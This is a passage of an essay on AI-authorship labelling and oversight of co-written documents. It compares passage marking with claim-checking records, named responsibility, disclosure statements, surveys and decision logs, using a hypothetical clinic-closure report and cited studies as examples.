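Marks can also fail even when the AI paragraphs are worse than the author's. Suppose that while writing page 7, the author asked a chatbot how patients would get to the next-nearest clinic. It answered that a bus runs there every 20 minutes, but that route ended last year. The author then wrote a paragraph arguing that closing the clinic would cause little hardship, and the report's recommendation depends on it. That paragraph would carry no mark because the author wrote it entirely in their own words.

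The paragraph with the most important error has no mark because a person wrote every word of it. A reviewer who picks ten paragraphs at random has a 25% chance of checking it. A reviewer who follows the marks will find more errors overall but miss this one.

A stricter labelling rule doesn't solve this. Even the any-touch rule leaves the paragraph unmarked, since AI never touched the text. The authority could mark every paragraph that AI had informed in any way, but if the author used a chatbot for background research, it might have to mark most of the report.

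### Marking who checked each claim

The alternative is to record who checked each claim, whoever wrote the words. For the clinic report, part of the record might look like this:

| Claim | Source | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic visits dropped by a third in March | Appointment records | The author |
| The bridge closure caused the drop | Interviews with clinic staff | A colleague |
| A bus runs to the next clinic every 20 minutes | A chatbot's answer | Nobody |

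The reviewer can use the third row to decide where to start. Suppose the author and colleagues have checked all the claims in 32 of the 40 paragraphs. Of the other eight, AI drafted three and people drafted five, including the one about the bus. The reviewer can check all eight in 48 minutes.

A record of claims also works better when a document is edited repeatedly. The clinic sentence contains two claims, one about the number of visits and one about the cause. Each needs the same check however often a person and a model reword the sentence. But if an edit changes "a third" to "half", the old check no longer applies, so the record has to identify the version the person checked.

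Origin still matters in this record because a reviewer has good reason to distrust a fact that came only from a chatbot. But the record tracks the source of the claim, which may differ from the source of the wording.

The main drawback is the time this takes. If a report makes 100 factual claims and each takes three minutes to check and log, the author needs five hours. The author could compromise by logging only the claims that the conclusion depends on. Labeling each paragraph, as with the review code that Xexéo proposes, would take less time, but the label might not show that one bus timetable went unchecked in a paragraph that someone had otherwise checked well.

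A careless author could also write their own name in every row. Listing the source makes this riskier, because a reviewer can look up the same timetable.

### Do readers use information about checking?

Some experimental evidence suggests that marking passages helps. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that labels should show what supports a passage instead of who wrote it. They had 81 people each read three short passages, on silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some passages were accurate and others contained invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China.

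Each person saw one passage with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one with a panel that showed how many of the passage's claims had support, such as "5/5 Claims Verified". They rated how factual each passage was, from 0 to 10.

| Display | False passages | True passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
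| Verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Readers couldn't tell the false passages from the true ones without a label, but they mostly could with the panel. That is partly because the researchers made sure the panel was always right. The experiment therefore shows that readers will use accurate information about checking, but not that anyone can supply it.

The banner's result is odd because the same banner appeared on true and false passages, so it couldn't have helped readers tell them apart. The topics may explain the gap. Everyone who saw the banner on a false passage was reading about quantum computing, while the true passages with a banner were about silk and matcha. The panel has a similar problem. Its only false passage was about matcha, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

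Zhang and colleagues also built software to do the checking. It splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one, and gives more weight to reputable sources. It also has the model answer the same question five times and lowers the score if the answers contradict each other. On 200 AI answers, 41 of them false, the software did little better than chance. It would score a true answer above a false one about 54% of the time, and 47% without the test for contradictions.

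Web searches can support a false claim if it is popular enough. The software used simple keyword matching and GPT-4o mini, now an old model, so a better system could probably do more. But a panel that wrongly reports "5/5 Claims Verified" could do more harm than no panel, because readers clearly trust the panel.

### Responsibility and credit

To assign responsibility, an overseer needs the name of someone who can correct the text and face the consequences if it is wrong. An overseer who learns from a mark that an AI system wrote paragraph 12 still has to find the person responsible, because an AI system can't pay a fine or publish a correction. Marks might even make responsibility less clear if authors start to treat errors in marked passages as the AI system's fault.

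*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to using AI throughout the research process, likewise argues that authors should remain responsible for their claims, citations and experiments whichever tools they used. Naming one responsible person is enough for a short document, but a paper with thirty authors may need to name several, so that one answers for the statistics and another for the fieldwork.

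To assign credit, the overseer needs to know who contributed the ideas, evidence and analysis as well as the wording. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite Resnik and Hosseini's argument that undisclosed AI use can distort the scientific record by hiding who did particular parts of the work. Marking AI-written passages would correct this only for the writing.

A statement describing the AI's role works better because it can also cover the ideas, evidence and analysis. Copyright is an exception because it protects wording, so a publisher may need to know which pages a person wrote.

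### Preventing deception

Readers are deceived about AI use when they have a false belief about how a text was written and the difference matters to them. Someone who receives an apology letter may care a great deal whether the sender chose the words, while someone reading a washing machine manual probably doesn't care who wrote it.

The concern is reasonable. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) points out that AI text is often impossible to distinguish from human text, especially when a writer blends it in gradually, which makes it harder for readers to judge whether they can trust the text and who is accountable for it. Some rules address deception directly. Xexéo describes a March 2026 policy from Brazil's national research council, CNPq, that forbids researchers from submitting AI-generated content as if a person had written it.

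Marking AI-written passages can correct a false belief about who wrote a text when AI wrote a distinct part of it, such as one chapter. In a heavily co-edited text, it may lead readers to think, mistakenly, that the unmarked paragraphs are purely human work.

A plain sentence about AI's main role is usually better than marking passages. For example, "I wrote this in Portuguese and an AI system translated it" prevents a likely misunderstanding. Marking every paragraph of the translation as AI text would be accurate under the surviving-words rule, but most readers would think a chatbot had written the paper.

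### Measuring AI use across a field

A journal editor or research funder may want to know how much of a field's writing involves AI and whether the amount is growing. They need comparable figures that also cover people who would rather not answer.

Marking passages achieves neither aim. Two labs could mark the same clinic sentence as 0% and 100% AI, and if thousands of such marks were added up, the total would be meaningless. Most authors also don't disclose AI use at all, even though 81% of the 816 researchers in a 2024 survey cited by Ahmetoglu and colleagues had used AI for some part of their research.

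Anonymous surveys give better figures on AI use than disclosure does, because respondents' reputations don't depend on their answers. Estimates based on vocabulary or watermarks don't need authors' cooperation. They can't show which papers used AI, but measuring overall use doesn't require that.

### Seeing where AI influenced a decision

Suppose the health authority receives 400 letters about the proposed closure and has an AI system summarize them. The summary lists three main concerns and leaves out wheelchair access, which 30 people had raised. An official reads the summary and writes the decision alone. The decision contains no AI text to mark, although the AI summary determined what the official knew about the public's objections.

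Conversely, an official might read all 400 letters, decide what to do, and dictate the reasons to a chatbot, which writes them up. Every paragraph would then be marked as AI-written, although AI had no influence on the decision.

An overseer needs to know what the official asked the AI system to do, what material it used, which options or facts it left out, and who accepted the result. A decision log could record this. An auditor could then compare the summary with a sample of the letters and notice that something was missing.

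Mirończuk calls it cognitive delegation when a person uses a model's output as a basis for deciding what to believe, choose or argue. Routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, normally doesn't affect those judgments. The official who relied on the summary delegated cognitively, while the one who dictated the reasons delegated a routine task. The most consequential kind of cognitive delegation may be letting a model frame the problem, since that determines what counts as relevant evidence. Mirończuk suggests that researchers ask themselves, "Is this still my research question?"

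### The six purposes compared

| Purpose | What the overseer needs to know | Do marked passages show it in a co-edited text? | What would work better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Which claims nobody has checked | Partly, if AI drafted whole blocks that nobody checked | A record of who checked each claim |
| Assigning responsibility | Who answers for the text | No | A named person |
| Giving credit | Who contributed ideas, evidence, analysis and wording | Only for wording, and only under a stated labelling rule | A role-based statement |
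| Preventing deception | Whether readers have a false belief about how the text came about | Sometimes, if AI wrote a distinct part | A plain sentence about AI's main role |
| Measuring AI use | How much AI people in the field use | No | Anonymous surveys, and estimates from vocabulary or watermarks |
| Overseeing decisions | Which facts, options or judgments AI supplied or left out | No | A decision log |

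### When nearly everything has an AI label

Even perfectly accurate labels become less informative as AI use spreads. Entropy, a measure from information theory, shows how quickly this happens. If a share *p* of all spans comes from AI, the average information in one label, in bits, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The table also shows how much information remains if 5% of the labels are wrong.

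| Share of spans from AI | Accurate labels | 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.71 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.04 bits |

In a field where AI writes 99% of passages, a reader who knows that figure learns almost nothing from an AI label. A human label is much more informative, at about 6.6 bits. It would make more sense there to mark what people wrote, as the Authors Guild already does for whole books.

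Software development at Anthropic is already close to this point. According to the company's October prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). The prospectus does not define a contribution, so the figure depends on an unstated labelling rule. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

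If each engineer's code got the same total review time as in 2024, each line would get about one forty-fifth as much. AI labels would do very little to reduce what reviewers have to check, because they would cover nine-tenths of the code. Reviewers who used the labels to skip everything a person wrote would still have about 40 times as much code to review as in 2024.

A label showing how much control AI had would be more informative than one showing only that AI took part. iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude takes part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development but reaches a level of automation called AL4 on only 26% of the tasks. By the same formula, an "AI took part" label carries at most 0.47 bits, while an "AL4" label carries 0.83. The AL4 share was 0% in February, according to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el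 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026), so AL4 work could soon become routine too, making its label less informative.

Entropy measures how hard a label is to predict, not how useful it is. A label recording the font used in the first draft can be hard to predict and still be irrelevant. An AI label that appears on nearly every document is predictable, but it might still matter to a court that needs to know about one of them. But the best argument for marking passages is that it helps direct scarce attention, and for that a label has to separate some passages from the rest.

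### Should authors vouch for their claims instead?

In October 2026, Mirończuk argued that disclosure rules ask the wrong question. They establish whether, where and how an author used a model, while responsible authorship depends on what Mirończuk calls authorial warrant, the ability to understand, justify and defend a particular claim. The argument has three steps:

1. Someone can take real responsibility for a claim only if they have access to the reasons for it.
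2. A disclosure describes what a model did. It does not establish whether the author understands those reasons.
3. Adding detail to the disclosure therefore doesn't fill the gap.

The clinic report's author would fail this test on page 7, because if asked how they knew about the bus, they could say only that a chatbot had told them. Marking passages does not reveal this problem, since it doesn't depend on who wrote the words.

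Under this standard, contributors need a warrant only for claims within their own part of the work, and they don't have to be able to produce a result from scratch. For example, a researcher could use code that a model wrote if they had tested it properly and could explain what it did. Mirończuk still wants authors to document AI use that affects a study's methods, such as generating synthetic data.

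If a journal wants a declaration about responsibility, Mirończuk suggests that authors confirm they followed their field's good practices. For literature searches, that would include checking every citation against its source. Some courts now require similar certificates.

A careless author can sign a statement such as "I checked every claim" as easily as a careful one. Zhang and colleagues draw on costly signaling theory, which holds that a signal is trustworthy only if it is very hard to fake. Mirończuk concedes that an attestation is "no more proof against bad faith than a conventional disclosure".

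It is also hard to audit without a record. Suppose a resident discovers that the bus no longer runs. The author could say they had checked a timetable that was out of date, which would be an honest mistake. A log containing the chatbot's answer but no timetable would suggest otherwise, although the author might have looked at the timetable on another device.

Mirończuk instead proposes questioning authors in person, without a model to help them, about their evidence, assumptions and methods. This has an advantage over disclosure because people often misremember which parts AI wrote, but an author who understands an argument should still be able to defend it.

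Live questioning suits a thesis defense, where examiners already do it, but it would be much harder for a journal with thousands of submissions. It also tests what an author understands at the time of questioning, so someone could publish an unchecked claim and learn the reasons for it just before the interview. Mirończuk acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether such questioning works or is fair.

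### Who pays for honesty?

Honest authors bear most of the burden of disclosure. They spend time on it, and readers may think less of them for it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite research in which people judged employees who used AI help as less competent, less motivated and less hireable than those who got help from other people. Mirończuk describes an experiment in which 402 Americans learned that a researcher had delegated part of a project either to a language model or to a PhD student. Those told about the model trusted the researcher less with future projects and expected less accurate results. They had no information about whether anyone had checked the work.

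Disclosure doesn't always reduce trust. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a study of research abstracts in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about where the text came from, while a disclosure resolved readers' suspicions and increased their trust. Abstracts that a person wrote and a model edited got the highest ratings for clarity. Disclosure may reduce trust less when readers already suspect AI use and the author can describe a limited role for it.

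Authors who stay silent usually face no cost at all. A simple model shows what it would take to change that. Let *c* be the cost of behaving honestly, *q* the chance that someone exposes a dishonest author, and *L* the loss if they do. A purely self-interested author is honest only if

*q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose checking the clinic report properly takes 10 hours, and being caught with a false statement would be as bad as losing 100 hours of work. The author will check the report only if the chance of being caught is above 10%. If that chance is 1%, being caught would have to be worse than losing 1,000 hours for the author to check.

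Most authors aren't purely self-interested, and many check their work because they want it to be right. But a rule also has to work on the authors who are purely self-interested. Raising *q* requires evidence, and detectors provide poor evidence because they give false alarms.

Marking passages makes the imbalance worse. It takes an honest author longer than writing a one-sentence disclosure, and it gives critics a list of paragraphs to attack. A dishonest author can leave out the marks, and it is hard to prove that any particular mark is missing, particularly if the passage needs one under one reasonable labelling rule but not under another.

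Mohapatra and Pruthi note that disclosing AI use in advance can help authors defend themselves if a detector wrongly flags them for breaking the rules. A record of the writing process would be even stronger evidence.

### A short statement with records behind it

Several of these methods can work together, because different people need different amounts of detail. A layered design would have three parts:

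- a short public statement of what AI did and how people checked it
- a named person who is responsible for the document
- a process record and a record of checked claims, which the author keeps and produces on request.

For the clinic report, the first two could fit in a few lines: "An AI system drafted the background section and helped with research on transport. The head of planning checked the visit numbers and travel times and is responsible for this report." That is short enough for residents to read and specific enough to be risky if false, which might prompt someone to look up the bus before signing.

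Mohapatra and Pruthi offer a template for such statements, in which authors list the tasks they used AI for and describe their checks, for example that two authors tested the code. They would require disclosure for tasks such as proposing hypotheses and make it optional for polishing text. They also suggest a separate field on the submission form, because a statement in the paper mainly serves readers, while reviewers need the information earlier.

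The statement could also indicate whether the prompts, drafts and review records are still available, which Xexéo's extended model rates as traceability. Readers would then know, without having to read those records, whether anyone could investigate the document later.

A layered design is limited by its weakest part. The named person needs enough time and authority to change the document, because a manager who approves fifty reports a day can accept responsibility for all of them without reading any.

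Someone outside the health authority must also have the right to request the records. Otherwise, a resident who loses the clinic has to rely on the authority to investigate itself. The rules would need to cover who can ask, how long authors must keep the records, and how to protect private material such as patients' details.

Producing records only on request works for investigations but not for finding errors before publication. Page 7 reads like any other page, so nobody would have a reason to ask about it. The reviewer should see the record of checked claims from the start, while the much longer process record can stay private unless a dispute arises.

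Random audits could discourage false statements. If a journal requested records from one author in twenty and an audit always exposed false statements, the chance of exposure would be 5%. To deter the author who could save 10 hours by not checking, the penalty would have to be equivalent to losing more than 200 hours, and a retraction could easily be that damaging to a researcher. Real audits would miss some false statements because logs have gaps, so the penalty would have to be larger or audits more frequent.

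Marking passages can still be useful in such a system, mainly before publication. If AI drafted the background section in one block and nobody has checked it yet, the author can shade it in the reviewer's copy. Once someone has checked the claims and later edits have mixed AI and human wording, the author can remove the shading and keep the marked version with the other records.
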